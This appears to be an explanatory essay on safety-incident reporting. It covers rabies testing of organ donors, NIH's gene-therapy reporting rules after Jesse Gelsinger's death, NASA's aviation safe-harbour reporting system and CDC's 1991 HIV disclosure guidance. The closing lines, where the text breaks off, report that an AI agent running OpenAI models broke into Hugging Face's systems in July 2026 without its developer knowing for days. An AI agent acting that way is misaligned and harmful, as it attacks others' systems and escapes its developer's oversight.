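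This case was the fourth known case of transplant-transmitted rabies in the United States since 1978. Transplant programmes do not routinely test donors for rabies because it is rare in people and hard to diagnose. An easy test might not have helped here. A stored blood sample from the donor had no rabies antibodies, and CDC confirmed the infection only by finding viral genetic material in a sample of his other kidney, after searching for specimens for several weeks.

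A routine test would also produce many false alarms. The chance that a donor with a positive result really has the infection is the test's positive predictive value. If p is the share of donors who are infected, s the share of infected donors whom the test detects, and f the share of uninfected donors whom it wrongly flags, then:

positive predictive value = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

In an invented example, hospitals test 15,000 donors a year with a quick test that detects every infection and wrongly flags one uninfected donor in 1,000. There have been four known cases since 1978, or about one every 12 years, which is one in 180,000 donors at this rate of testing. Over 12 years, the test would find the one infected donor and wrongly flag about 180 others. About 1 in 181 positive results would therefore be correct, a predictive value of 0.6 per cent.

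If hospitals rejected every flagged donor, and each could have given three organs, about 540 usable organs would be wasted. The four cases caused seven deaths among recipients in about 47 years, or roughly two every 12 years. Testing would then cause more deaths than it prevented if more than about one in 300 of the wasted organs led to a death on the waiting list. Doctors may have missed some rabies deaths among transplant patients, but the result would be reversed only if they had missed a great many.

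The same test would be far more useful if hospitals used it only on donors with a suspicious history. Suppose one donor in 1,000 has had a recent animal bite or scratch and has unexplained brain symptoms, and that the infected donor is among them. Hospitals would then test about 180 people in 12 years instead of 180,000. They would expect 0.2 false positives for the one true positive, which raises the predictive value to about 85 per cent. But this only works if somebody asks the family about bites and scratches and the family knows about them.

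In the Idaho case, the donor questionnaire recorded the skunk scratch, but transplant teams had no standard guidance on how to respond. Earnest and colleagues therefore recommend that teams consider consulting public health officials if a donor was bitten or scratched in the past year by an animal that can carry rabies, especially if the donor also had acute brain symptoms. The recommendation adds no test for other donors.

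Doctors can also treat recipients after the transplant, which reduces the need for testing beforehand. Across the four US cases, all six recipients who received preventive treatment survived, and the other seven died. Three people had received cornea tissue from the Idaho donor. Doctors removed the grafts and gave all three people preventive treatment, and none developed rabies.

### What to do with a positive result

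An authority can tolerate more false positives when donors are easy to replace. The FDA excluded all health workers from donating stool, which turned away many people who carried no resistant bacteria, but a stool bank can recruit other volunteers, and a rejected volunteer loses little. Positive laboratory results are also more likely to be correct when the infection is common. If a quarter of stool donors carry resistant bacteria and a test wrongly flags one non-carrier in 1,000, more than 99 per cent of its positive results are correct.

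A living kidney donor who tests positive can take a second, different test, and the surgeon can usually postpone the operation until the result arrives. A second test matters for any rare infection, including HIV among health workers, because many first positives may be wrong. If two tests each give a false positive for one uninfected person in 1,000, and their errors are independent, only one in a million uninfected people will test positive on both. Repeating the same test may help much less, because whatever caused the first error may cause it again.

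There may be no time for a second test after a donor has died. A rule that surgeons must reject every donor who tests positive is easy to enforce, but it wastes organs when most positives are false. For an infection that doctors can treat after exposure, the rule could let the surgeon explain the result to the recipient and go ahead with the transplant if both agree. A patient who may not live until the next offer could reasonably accept a kidney from a donor who tested positive for rabies if the chance of infection was 0.6 per cent and preventive treatment could begin immediately.

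## Writing the rule on reporting to authorities

Tests never catch every danger, so authorities also need reports of harms that occur afterward. US gene-therapy trials already had a strict reporting rule in September 1999, when a trial at the University of Pennsylvania killed an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger. Officials then discovered that most researchers had ignored the rule, and they spent the next two years rewriting it.

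### What the Pennsylvania team had not reported

Gelsinger had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver fails to clear ammonia from the blood. The trial tested whether a disabled adenovirus could safely carry a working copy of the missing gene into the liver. Each group of volunteers received a higher dose than the last, and Gelsinger was the second person to receive the highest dose. According to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*, Gelsinger died 98 hours after the infusion from a massive immune reaction to the virus.

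The trial participant died on 17 September, and by 20 September the team had reported the death to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research. Amy Patterson, who ran the NIH office that received such reports, told senators that the investigators had immediately named the gene transfer as the direct cause (Patterson, 2000, *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D.*). The FDA stopped the trial at once and contacted the sponsors of similar ones. In October it halted two other trials that delivered high doses of adenovirus to the liver.

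The team had failed to keep the FDA properly informed before the death. According to Steinbrook, some earlier volunteers had developed liver abnormalities so severe that the trial's own plan required a pause, and the researchers did not immediately notify the FDA. They were also slow to tell the agency that monkeys given a higher dose of the virus had developed liver failure and a clotting disorder. Some of the monkeys died. The researchers had also changed the trial's plan several times without notifying the FDA.

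The monkey results are weaker evidence than they may appear, because those monkeys had received about 15 times Gelsinger's dose, and at his dose monkeys showed only minor liver damage. The university has always maintained that nobody could have foreseen his death. But the volunteers' liver results came from people who had received lower doses than he did. If the FDA had seen those results in time, it would have had good reason to question the next dose increase.

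### How many events researchers had reported

NIH's guidelines applied to every institution it funded for research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different sources. They required investigators to report any serious adverse event "immediately", even if the treatment had not caused it. After Gelsinger's death, NIH asked everyone running trials with adenovirus for their safety data. The replies brought the total to 691 serious adverse events, of which researchers had reported only 39 as required, or less than 6 per cent according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*.

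The official records count events, though some accounts treat the 691 as volunteers. *Gene Therapy*, from Representative Waxman's office, lists a letter of 31 January 2000 asking NIH for copies of "the 652 adverse event reports". Two days later, Senator Bill Frist called the same 652 "previously unreported serious adverse events" as he opened the hearing published as the U.S. Senate's *Gene therapy* (2000). Adding the 39 gives 691. One volunteer can suffer several events, so the number of people was probably smaller.

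NIH later raised the total to 970, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*. If the number reported on time stayed at 39, researchers had reported only 4 per cent of events on time, or about one in 25 instead of one in 18.

Gene therapy probably did not cause most of these events. Patterson attributed them largely to the patients' underlying diseases, other treatments such as chemotherapy, or known effects of the virus such as fever. But some of the late reports were alarming. At another medical centre, investigators had suspended a trial in June 1999 after three of the first six participants died and a seventh fell seriously ill. The participants had terminal cancer, so the deaths may have had nothing to do with the treatment, but NIH had no chance to investigate them at the time.

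Researchers gave two explanations for not reporting to NIH, according to California Healthline. Some thought the duty to report had ended when NIH lost its power to approve trials, although every approval letter mentioned the requirement. Others admitted that news of a death could frighten a company's investors, even if the treatment had not caused it. NIH could withdraw funding from institutions that broke the rule, but it apparently did not notice how few reports it received until it asked for the data.

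### From the first draft to the final text

NIH published its first proposal on 22 November 1999. The proposal kept the duty to report every serious event, but defined "serious" and set a deadline, which Relias Media's *NIH: Report all adverse events in gene studies* gives as 15 calendar days from the event. Reports would also have been public unless NIH allowed an exception, because some companies had begun to mark theirs as confidential. BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) mentions an investigator who had asked NIH to treat a reported death as confidential.

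Seachrist reported for BioWorld that members of NIH's own Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which reviewed gene-therapy trials in public, resisted the proposal in March 2000. They disagreed about which events to report and how quickly.

A separate working group appointed by the NIH director was also divided. It published its conclusions that July in NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000). Some members wanted only the FDA to receive reports, because they thought two sets of rules created confusion and did little for patients. A few wanted NIH to receive every report immediately and publish the raw data with patients' identities removed. The majority wanted NIH to keep receiving reports directly, but on the same terms as the FDA, and to publish analysed data.

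NIH adopted the majority's view in a second proposal on 12 December 2000. The proposal limited fast reporting to events that were serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the treatment, the same three conditions as in the FDA's rule for drug trials, 21 CFR 312.32. The public sent 38 comments. Two trade associations, four companies and two patient groups objected to NIH receiving raw data at all, while other commenters thought the new threshold was too narrow. The advisory committee supported the proposal on 8 March 2001 by twelve votes to none, with one abstention, and NIH published the final text that November in *Recombinant DNA Research* (2001).

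| Version | Events to report quickly | Deadline | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in force in 1999 | All serious events | "Immediately" | Expected, but not spelled out for these reports |
| First proposal, November 1999 | All serious events | 15 days from the event | Public unless NIH made an exception |
| Second proposal, December 2000 | Serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the treatment | 15 days after the sponsor heard of the event, or 7 if it was fatal or life-threatening | No report would count as confidential |
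| Final text, November 2001 | Same as the second proposal | Same as the second proposal | NIH would judge each claim of confidentiality |

The final text also required a report within 15 days of any animal test that suggested a significant risk to people. Under that rule, the Pennsylvania team would have had to tell NIH about the monkeys. All other serious events went into an annual report.

In March 2004 NIH and the FDA opened GeMCRIS, an online database of gene-therapy trials through which investigators could also file their reports. The system lasted about 15 years. In 2018 the heads of the two agencies argued that gene therapy no longer needed special oversight and that NIH's reviews mostly duplicated the FDA's. NIH changed its guidelines in April 2019 so that investigators no longer had to send it their trial plans or safety reports, though they still had to report to the FDA.

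### Deciding what to report

NIH's old rule set the broadest possible threshold for reporting serious events, but it produced almost no reports. When NIH finally pressed for them, hundreds arrived within months, and many did not explain why the patient had died. A broad rule can fail first because people ignore it and then because the authority receives more reports than it can sort.

NIH estimated that the new threshold would cut the number of fast reports by about 90 per cent, to 120 a year. The old rule should therefore have produced about 1,200 a year, or 23 a week. NIH assumed that each report would take an hour to write, and about 200 trials were open, so full compliance would have taken roughly six hours per trial per year. That workload did little to excuse a failure to report. A stronger argument for a narrow threshold is that NIH staff might have skimmed a report of an unexpected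 reaction after reading nine about the ordinary progress of cancer.

But under a narrow threshold, somebody has to decide whether the treatment might have caused the event, and one case may not contain enough information to tell. Suppose a gene therapy raises the death rate among very ill cancer patients from 20 to 30 per cent. In a trial with six patients, the expected number of deaths rises from 1.2 to 1.8, which nobody would notice, so each investigator could honestly blame the cancer and send no fast report. Only someone who sees the deaths from many such trials together can detect the danger. In 50 trials, the expected number of deaths rises from 60 to 90, and if the therapy were harmless, the chance of seeing 90 or more would be less than one in 10,000.

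NIH tried to solve this with the annual reports and a new board that would meet four times a year to look for patterns across trials. This was sensible but slow, because the annual report was due within 60 days of the anniversary of the trial's application to the FDA. If a patient died just after one anniversary, the board might not learn of the death for 14 months.

The new threshold might also have missed the most useful warning in the Pennsylvania trial. Unlike a death, a disability or a hospital stay, an abnormal liver test without symptoms counted as serious only if a doctor judged that it put the volunteer in danger and might need treatment. The consent form had listed liver inflammation as a risk, so the team could perhaps have argued that the results were expected too. A better trigger would have been the trial's own stopping rule. Investigators should have to report any result that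 requires them to pause the trial, whatever they think caused it. This would add few reports, because most trials never reach that point, and it would leave much less to the investigators' judgement.

### Who reports, and when the clock starts

The FDA required the sponsor to report, while NIH required the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the trial, to do so. In its final text, NIH let investigators delegate the task to the sponsor if they told NIH in writing whom to contact, but still held them accountable for any lapse. This is a good arrangement because two parties who share a duty can each assume the other has done it.

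The person who knows most about an event may also have the most to lose by reporting it. James Wilson, the Pennsylvania trial's sponsor and one of its investigators, had founded a company that held rights to his gene-therapy discoveries, and he and his family owned 30 per cent of it. When another company agreed to buy it in August 2000, his share was worth about $13.5 million. Wilson denied that money had influenced any clinical decision. The new rule required people in his position to judge whether their own product might have caused a harm. Some commenters had objected to this, and NIH replied that the monitoring plans required for each trial would provide a second check.

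When a reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a volunteer dies at home on 1 March, the family tells the investigator on 20 March, and the investigator tells the sponsor on 30 March. Under the first proposal, the report would have been due on 16 March, four days before the investigator knew of the death. Under the final text, it would have been due on 6 April, seven days after the sponsor heard, so the investigator's ten-day delay did not count toward the deadline.

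If the reporting period started when anyone on the research team learned of the death, the report would be due on 27 March. This seems the fairest choice because it does not punish people for what they could not know, and nobody gains time by passing the news on slowly. But it rewards a team that avoids finding out, so the rule should also set how often investigators must check on their volunteers.

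A reporting deadline can also run from when someone decides the treatment may be responsible, as the 15-day deadline in the current drug-trial rule does. NIH used this starting point for events that investigators first judged unrelated and later reconsidered, and for events that occurred after a trial ended. It also told investigators not to wait for definitive proof before reporting. If they could wait, a team that reached no conclusion would never have to report.

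### Who receives the reports, and who can read them

In 1999 the FDA could stop a trial and NIH could not, but the law required the FDA to keep most of what companies told it confidential. NIH could publish what it received and warn other researchers. After Gelsinger's death, the FDA began sending NIH weekly notices of the adverse events it had received. The notices helped NIH notice missing reports, but the information stayed confidential, so NIH still had to ask the investigator before publishing any details.

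Three members of the working group, Bob Roehr, Debra Lappin and Ruth Macklin, proposed that investigators file a single electronic report in a standard format with a central office, which would immediately pass the relevant parts to each agency. This would have removed the objection that reporting twice wasted effort. But they also wanted the office to receive reports of every serious event in real time, whether or not the treatment was suspected of causing it. NIH instead kept two recipients and applied the same deadlines and criteria to both, which was less ambitious and easier to agree on.

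The companies objected to public reports mainly because rivals could learn too much from them. A list of adverse events by dose might reveal how far a trial had progressed and which doses worked. This concern is reasonable for some details, such as manufacturing methods, but it is a poor reason to hide a patient's death, which other patients need to know about before they volunteer. In September 1999, just before Gelsinger's death, the advisory committee had already declared that investigators should not mark any part of an adverse event report as confidential.

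NIH was more cautious than the committee in its final text. A company could still label information as a trade secret, and if NIH found the label justified, it would not publish the information without the owner's consent. NIH said existing law required this. The new safety board would review the reports in closed session and present combined data in public. The working group's majority had preferred such analysis to raw reports because a list of deaths without context can mislead, especially in trials where many patients are already dying. But outsiders cannot check the analysis. NIH could have met both concerns by publishing each report, without names or trade secrets, once its analysis was ready, as the three dissenting members suggested.

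### Safe harbour and the Aviation Safety Reporting System

Penalties for failing to report often come late, and investigators who don't report may never face one if their patients survive. The FDA shut down all trials at Wilson's institute in January 2000 and rejected his written explanations in 2002, but the Justice Department didn't reach its settlements until February 2005. The University of Pennsylvania paid $517,496, and Wilson accepted restrictions on his research with human subjects until 2010. Neither he nor the university admitted the government's allegations.

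A safe harbour is meant to encourage reports by promising that people who report in good faith will escape some penalty. The best-known example comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The controller had cleared the crew for the approach, which they took to mean they could descend at once. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake a few weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to TWA.

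In 1975 the FAA started a programme to collect such reports from all airlines. But pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Its staff remove the names of the people involved before adding a report to the database. They also return the part of the form that identifies the sender to that person, stamped with the date.

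Pilots can use the stamped slip as proof if the FAA later accuses them of breaking a rule. The FAA may still record the violation, but under its advisory circular on the programme it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was unintentional.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the past five years.
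4. The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the day when he or she learned or should have learned of it.

The waiver gives pilots a reason to report their mistakes. Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude, the penalty is a 60-day suspension, and the FAA has a 10 per cent chance of finding out on its own. The expected penalty is six days if the pilot says nothing, 60 days if the pilot reports the mistake without protection, and zero if the pilot reports it with the waiver. The FAA gives up an average of six days' suspension per mistake, and in return it learns about the nine in ten mistakes it would otherwise have missed.

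Excluding accidents fits the same reasoning, since the authorities will hear about them anyway and would gain little by offering immunity. US operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, under a separate rule with no such waiver. The five-year condition prevents careless pilots from using the system repeatedly to avoid punishment. The waiver covers only FAA penalties and does not stop an injured passenger from suing, so it is much narrower than the liability relief under discussion for AI companies.

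NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and it alerts the FAA and others when a report describes a fixable hazard. This is strong evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient and benefit from reporting. The evidence that the reports prevent crashes is weaker. Airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but aircraft and training have also improved. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which probably did more than the reports to prevent that kind of accident.

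As with the FDA's public database, users cannot tell from the reports how often something happens. Pilots who think the FAA has noticed a mistake have an extra reason to file a report, and more pilots may report once they hear about the waiver.

Gene-therapy researchers had no comparable protection in 1999. The team reported Gelsinger's death without it. A waiver might have encouraged them to report the earlier liver and monkey results if they had overlooked the duty to do so and feared the consequences of admitting it late. If they had hidden the results on purpose, the first condition would have ruled out a waiver.

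NASA's confidentiality would be harder to copy. Officials can usually fix an air traffic hazard without knowing which pilot reported it, but the FDA cannot pause a dangerous trial unless it knows which one it is. A safe harbour for medical researchers would therefore have to spare them the penalty while giving the regulator their names and the power to stop their work.

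## Telling the people exposed and the public

Reporting to a regulator does not warn the patients at risk. After the Florida dental case, CDC had to decide whether surgeons and dentists with HIV should tell patients about their infection before operating, and it published its guidance in July 1991. Within four months, Congress had made a version of that guidance a condition of federal health funding. CDC has since withdrawn the guidance.

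### CDC's 1991 recommendations

CDC aimed its advice at "exposure-prone" procedures, in which a surgeon or dentist who is cut is likely to bleed into the patient. Typically the surgeon feels for a needle tip inside the body, or works with fingers and a sharp instrument together in a cramped space that is hard to see into. CDC named certain oral, heart, bowel, obstetric and gynaecological operations as examples and left professional bodies and hospitals to draw up the full lists.

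CDC made three recommendations for people who performed these procedures:

1. They should know whether they had HIV. Unless they were immune to hepatitis B, they should also know whether they carried that virus.
2. If they had HIV or a highly infectious form of hepatitis B, they should stop performing exposure-prone procedures until they had consulted an expert panel, which would advise when, if ever, they could continue. The panel might include the worker's own doctor, an infectious disease specialist, someone who knew the procedure and a public health official.
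3. If they did continue, they should tell patients about the infection beforehand.

Infected workers could continue all their other work, including less risky invasive procedures, if they followed the usual rules on gloves, hand washing and sterile instruments. A surgeon with HIV could therefore examine patients without telling them about the infection, but would need the panel's advice and have to make sure the patient knew before guiding a needle by touch deep in the pelvis. CDC advised against compulsory testing because it thought the risk too small to justify the expense.

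The third recommendation probably amounted to a ban. Mike and Ostrowsky expected it to end exposure-prone work by anyone known to be infected, except perhaps on patients who had HIV themselves. Opinion polls supported this expectation. The National Commission on AIDS, a federal advisory body, reported in *Preventing HIV Transmission in Health Care Settings* (1992) that over 90 per cent of Americans thought a doctor with HIV should tell patients, and that those polled said they would not use such a doctor.

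### Why CDC acted on a small risk

CDC called the risk of catching hepatitis B from an infected worker small and the risk of catching HIV probably even smaller. By then investigators had tested more than 4,000 patients of infected workers and found no transmission outside the Florida practice.

CDC based its decision to act largely on evidence about hepatitis B, which spreads in the same ways as HIV but much more easily. A health worker pricked by a needle carrying highly infectious hepatitis B blood has about a 30 per cent chance of infection, compared with 0.3 per cent for HIV. In 12 of the 20 published clusters of patients infected with hepatitis B by health workers, the worker had not routinely worn gloves, so ordinary precautions might have prevented some of these clusters. In the other eight, five obstetricians or gynaecologists and three heart surgeons infected patients despite wearing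 gloves.

Seven American workers linked to clusters went back to invasive procedures with extra precautions, such as wearing two pairs of gloves or giving up the riskiest operations, but two of them infected more patients. CDC therefore had good evidence that careful surgeons could still pass on a blood-borne virus, but almost none on how often this happened with HIV. It described the extra precautions as prudent until it had more data.

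According to Relias Media's *Pressure mounts for CDC to change guidelines for infected HCWs*, CDC was looking for a middle ground while legislators were proposing mandatory tests for health workers. This political pressure may partly explain why CDC recommended disclosure for a risk it thought too small to justify compulsory testing.

### The response of Congress and the states

A few days after CDC published its recommendations, the Senate voted to go much further and make it a crime for health workers who knew they had HIV to perform invasive procedures without telling the patient. The penalty would have been a fine of up to $10,000, at least ten years in prison, or both. Senator Jesse Helms's amendment passed 81 to 18, according to Relias Media's *Could reopening HIV guidelines lead to restrictions for infected providers?* A House bill would have required HIV tests for health workers and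 disclosure of positive results to patients. It would also have given workers the right to know their patients' HIV status.

In October the two chambers dropped the criminal penalties and the compulsory tests. The U.S. Code's *Information for health and public safety workers* reproduces the statute they passed, dated 28 October 1991. It gave each state's public health official one year to certify that the state had adopted CDC's guidelines or equivalent ones. A state that missed the deadline without an extension would lose its Public Health Service Act funding until it complied. States also had to decide how to discipline health workers who broke the guidelines. The statute made an exception for emergencies in which a patient's life or limb was in danger.

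This put pressure on the states but left them much freedom. CDC had written its guidelines as advice, using "should" throughout, and the statute did not define "equivalent". New York and Michigan concentrated on training and infection control and rejected mandatory disclosure, while Illinois was preparing rules stricter than CDC's. About five years later all the states had complied, but their rules still differed considerably, including on whether patients had to be told about a surgeon's infection.

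In August 1991, CDC announced that it would publish a national list of exposure-prone procedures, which it hoped to finish by mid-November. Most medical associations refused to help. The National Commission on AIDS says the associations reviewed the evidence and found too little to support a list. According to Relias Media, many groups also feared that cooperating would lead to mandatory testing and discrimination.

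The expert panels therefore had to judge for themselves which operations were too risky. William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University, told Relias Media that nobody had national data on how many workers had gone before a panel or what the panels had decided. Without those records, CDC could not tell whether its advice was protecting patients or how many careers it had ended. Congress could have asked the states for this information when it required them to certify their rules.

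### The argument for a right to know

The argument for disclosure is that patients should decide for themselves which risks to accept. In a 1991 editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Marcia Angell wrote that patients had a right to know about a surgeon's HIV infection because there was a remote chance of an exchange of blood. HIV was then almost always fatal. A patient under anaesthetic cannot see whether the surgeon has been cut, and a surgeon whose income depends on operating is not the best person to decide whether the risk matters.

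Several lawyers disagreed because they thought the risk was too unlikely to require disclosure. To obtain informed consent, doctors must tell patients about a treatment's important risks, and a risk's importance depends on how likely it is as well as how bad it would be. One of the lawyers added that the duty covers the risks of the treatment and has not traditionally extended to remote risks from the person giving it. This objection seems weak, since a patient may care just as much about a surgeon's unsteady hands as about a drug's side effects.

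A better objection is that patients who learn only a surgeon's HIV status may make worse choices. CDC's highest draft estimate was one infection in 42,000 operations by an infected surgeon. Suppose 1 per cent of an infected surgeon's patients die from the operation, and a patient who learns of the infection switches to a surgeon whose death rate is 1.01 per cent. The switch adds a risk of death of one in 10,000, about four times the risk of infection it removes. Patients rarely see surgeons' death rates, so they could easily make this mistake.

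However, this is an argument for telling patients more. If an equally good surgeon is available next week, a patient loses very little by switching and has no reason to accept even a tiny risk of a fatal infection. The case against a disclosure rule has to rest mainly on the rule's effects on health workers and other patients.

### Deterred testing and lost careers

CDC wanted surgeons to know their HIV status, but its other recommendations gave them a reason not to find out. Surgeons who never took a test had nothing to disclose, and a positive result could end their careers. Mike and Ostrowsky warned of this in November 1991. They also expected fear of lawsuits to make "voluntary" tests compulsory in practice. Minnesota's medical board was already considering whether to require doctors to prove they did not have HIV before renewing their licences.

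Compulsory tests would have solved the problem of deterrence, but they would have been expensive. A 350-bed teaching hospital in San Francisco would have had to test 1,080 workers for HIV and hepatitis B in the first year, at an estimated direct cost of $860,000. In a CDC survey of 3,420 orthopaedic surgeons, only two (0.06 per cent) had HIV. At that rate, the hospital would expect to find 0.6 workers with HIV, at a cost of more than $1.3 million for each one found. The surgeons had volunteered for the survey, and HIV may have been more common among the hospital's staff, so the true cost per infected worker could be much lower. Some of the money would also have paid for hepatitis B testing.

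Even then, the tests would have missed recent infections. The National Commission on AIDS pointed out that surgeons who stopped operating after every needlestick until they tested negative might never return to work.

The damage to careers is hard to measure. In Relias Media's *Rules for infected health care workers criticized*, an advocate for change says, citing anecdotal reports, that many health workers with HIV lost their jobs, often because employers feared lawsuits and bad publicity. CDC had little information of its own. The American Medical Association was reportedly preparing an insurance policy that would pay $500,000 to infected doctors who gave up or limited their practice, which suggests that the association took the risk to careers seriously.

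The Commission was also worried about patients with HIV. If an infection at work could also end a career, doctors had another reason to avoid patients who might have the virus. At least 40 health professionals had caught HIV at work by 1992, while the only known transmission from worker to patient was from one dentist to five patients. Policies to protect workers relied on the workers' own precautions and did not require patients to take tests or disclose the results, largely out of respect for patients' privacy.

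The Commission proposed restricting only workers who could not follow infection control rules, were incompetent or had already infected someone. The last condition would not protect the first patient a worker infected. But good infection control protects patients from every infected surgeon, including those a disclosure rule would miss because they don't know they are infected. Relias Media's *Vague state laws keep enforcement sketchy* reports that Gostin, a legal scholar, later reached a similar view in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. He wrote that the risk to patients was exceedingly low and the burden on workers significant, and he called on Congress and CDC to reform the policy.

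Mike and Ostrowsky suggested a compromise that would have helped at least some of these workers. CDC had already stated that infected workers posed no risk if they performed no invasive procedures and followed the usual precautions, so legislators could have protected them from lawsuits by statute. They could have extended this protection to less risky invasive procedures, with an exception for careless work. Patients would have lost almost nothing, and nurses and family doctors would have had less reason to avoid testing.

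### Why CDC retired the HIV guidance

CDC called its precautions interim but set no date for reviewing them. In 1995 David Bell, who headed the agency's work on HIV in hospitals, said state health departments had advised against reopening the debate because they had found ways to apply the policy and did not want another public fight. Bell also worried that the look-back results, though reassuring, had serious limitations, and that new evidence on hepatitis might prompt legislators to intervene again. Officials kept a rule they had doubts about, partly because they feared Congress or a state might pass something worse.

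Since the mid-1990s, combinations of drugs have been able to reduce HIV in a person's blood to undetectable levels. In *International guidelines for the management of healthcare workers living with HIV*, Diel and Nienhaus (2026) report no confirmed case in modern health care of a worker with suppressed HIV infecting a patient. Diel and colleagues explain that the current rules rely less on the look-back studies than on biological evidence that people whose virus stays suppressed are not infectious.

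The Society for Healthcare Epidemiology of America (SHEA), which represents hospital infection specialists, once advised workers with HIV to voluntarily avoid certain procedures. It did so because hepatitis B was the only model available, one of its experts explains in Relias Media's *New SHEA guidelines relax restrictions on tasks performed by infected workers*. SHEA later dropped that advice.

CDC has since added a notice to its 1991 text stating that the HIV guidance "is retired" and that recommendations from 2012 have replaced the part on hepatitis B. The notice gives no date or reason for the retirement. It was there by October 2020, when SHEA (2020) issued its own new guidance, citing better treatments and the low rate of transmission. CDC probably had the same reasons. The 1991 statute still appears in the notes to the U.S. Code, so some state rules may still be based on advice that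 CDC has retired.

An invented example shows why a disclosure rule could make sense in 1991 and do harm later. Suppose 100 surgeons have HIV. Without a disclosure rule, 80 of them get tested and learn they are infected, and all 100 keep operating. With the rule, only 60 get tested, and those 60 stop operating. The table shows how many surgeons could still infect a patient, assuming that modern treatment makes everyone who knows they are infected non-infectious.

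| | Without effective treatment | With effective treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure rule | 100 | 20 |
| Disclosure rule | 40 | 40 |

Without effective treatment, the rule cuts the number from 100 to 40, even though it deters some surgeons from getting tested. When effective treatment is available, that deterrence raises the number from 20 to 40. The real figures are unknown, but hepatitis B offers some support for the second column. In the decade before SHEA's 2020 guidance, the literature contained only two reported cases of health workers passing hepatitis B to patients. Both were surgeons who were untreated because they did not know they were infected.

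Several countries now regularly test health workers with HIV and do not require them to tell patients beforehand. The usual limit is 200 copies of the virus per millilitre of blood, though Germany sets it at 50. In the United Kingdom, a surgeon with HIV must have two results below 200, at least 12 weeks apart, before performing exposure-prone procedures, and must then take a test every 12 weeks. A surgeon who misses a test must stop performing these procedures until two new results show that the virus is suppressed. This protects patients better than a warning would, because it keeps an infectious surgeon out of the operating theatre whether or not the patient understands the risk.

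### Telling patients after an exposure

Under CDC's 1991 guidelines, infected health workers were supposed to tell every future patient before an exposure-prone procedure, but health officials were to decide case by case whether to tell past patients, based on risk, confidentiality and available resources. This made some sense in 1991, because a future patient could avoid the risk entirely and doctors had no very effective treatment for a past patient who turned out to be infected. But even then, a past patient who tested positive could avoid infecting a partner. Now that treatment works well, past patients who may already be infected have a stronger claim to be told than future patients do.

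CDC took a similar view of hepatitis B in 2012. It saw no clear justification for routinely telling patients about a worker's infection, but made exceptions for cases where the worker had infected a patient or exposed one to infected blood.

A hospital must act quickly when an exposure is recent. If a surgeon bled into a patient's wound this morning, drugs may still prevent infection, but a delay of a few days could make them useless. Spain's 2023 recommendations, as Diel and Nienhaus describe them, require hospitals to tell the patient about the exposure and offer the drugs, while keeping the worker's name and HIV status confidential. The patient can decide whether to take the drugs without knowing whose blood it was. A patient who met only one surgeon may still guess. A hospital can make this harder by referring to "a member of the operating team" and by following the same procedure after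 every exposure, whatever the worker's HIV status.

If the exposure happened years ago, a few more weeks' delay matters much less, and the hospital can first work out who was at risk. The University of Chicago's hospital used that time well to identify the 88 patients with the riskiest procedures, then contacted only them and offered them tests. Telling all 904 people in the billing records at once would have frightened hundreds whose risk was close to zero.

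Many patients do not take a test even when investigators contact them individually. Investigators reached 1,652 of the Nashville surgeon's patients according to Mike and Ostrowsky, or 1,340 according to CDC. Either way, only about a third of those still alive took a test. About 4 per cent of the air force surgeon's patients, who heard about the risk only through publicity, took one. The two groups differed in other ways, but a personal invitation is probably much harder to ignore than a news story.

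A letter is only useful if the patient can act on it, so it should state when the exposure happened, roughly how large the risk is, and where to get a free and confidential test. If the exposure was recent, it should also give a date for a second test. Hospitals need money for this, and Mike and Ostrowsky suggested that the federal government could help pay for notification and follow-up studies. They also wanted public health agencies to give clearer guidance on when to start notifying patients, because lawsuits and public opinion might otherwise force a hospital to contact people whether or not it made medical sense.

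In the United Kingdom, whether to notify patients now depends partly on the worker's HIV level. If a surgeon's level reaches 1,000 copies per millilitre, the surgeon must stop exposure-prone work at once and take another test after ten days. If the second test confirms the result, officials assess the risk in full and may decide to notify patients. The threshold gives officials a reason to act before any patient is known to be infected, and it spares most patients of workers with HIV an alarming letter.

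### Telling the public

A public announcement can reach people whose records are lost, as the Florida dentist's open letter did, but it also reaches millions of people who were never exposed. The National Commission on AIDS wrote that the headlines in the summer of 1991 might have given readers the impression that AIDS mainly affected dentists, surgeons and their patients. It thought CDC's recommendations had contributed to the alarm. People could reasonably assume that an agency would not ask surgeons to stop operating over a trivial danger, whatever it wrote about the size of the risk.

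CDC could have given the public a better sense of the risk's scale by publishing its draft estimate of 13 to 128 infected patients and explaining the estimate's weaknesses. Experts criticised the estimate at an open meeting in February 1991, and CDC left it out of its July recommendations, saying only that the risk was small and could not yet be assessed precisely. The estimate was shaky, but even its highest figure would have meant that fewer than one in 7,000 American HIV infections came from a surgeon or dentist. CDC could also have compared the risk with one patients already accepted, such as dying from a reaction to the anaesthetic, which Mike and Ostrowsky considered much more likely.

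## The 2026 Hugging Face incident tested against the reporting laws

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, found out only four days later. California already had a law, SB 53, that requires AI developers to report certain incidents to the state, but a state official said in August that this incident did not meet the threshold.

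### Early signs at OpenAI

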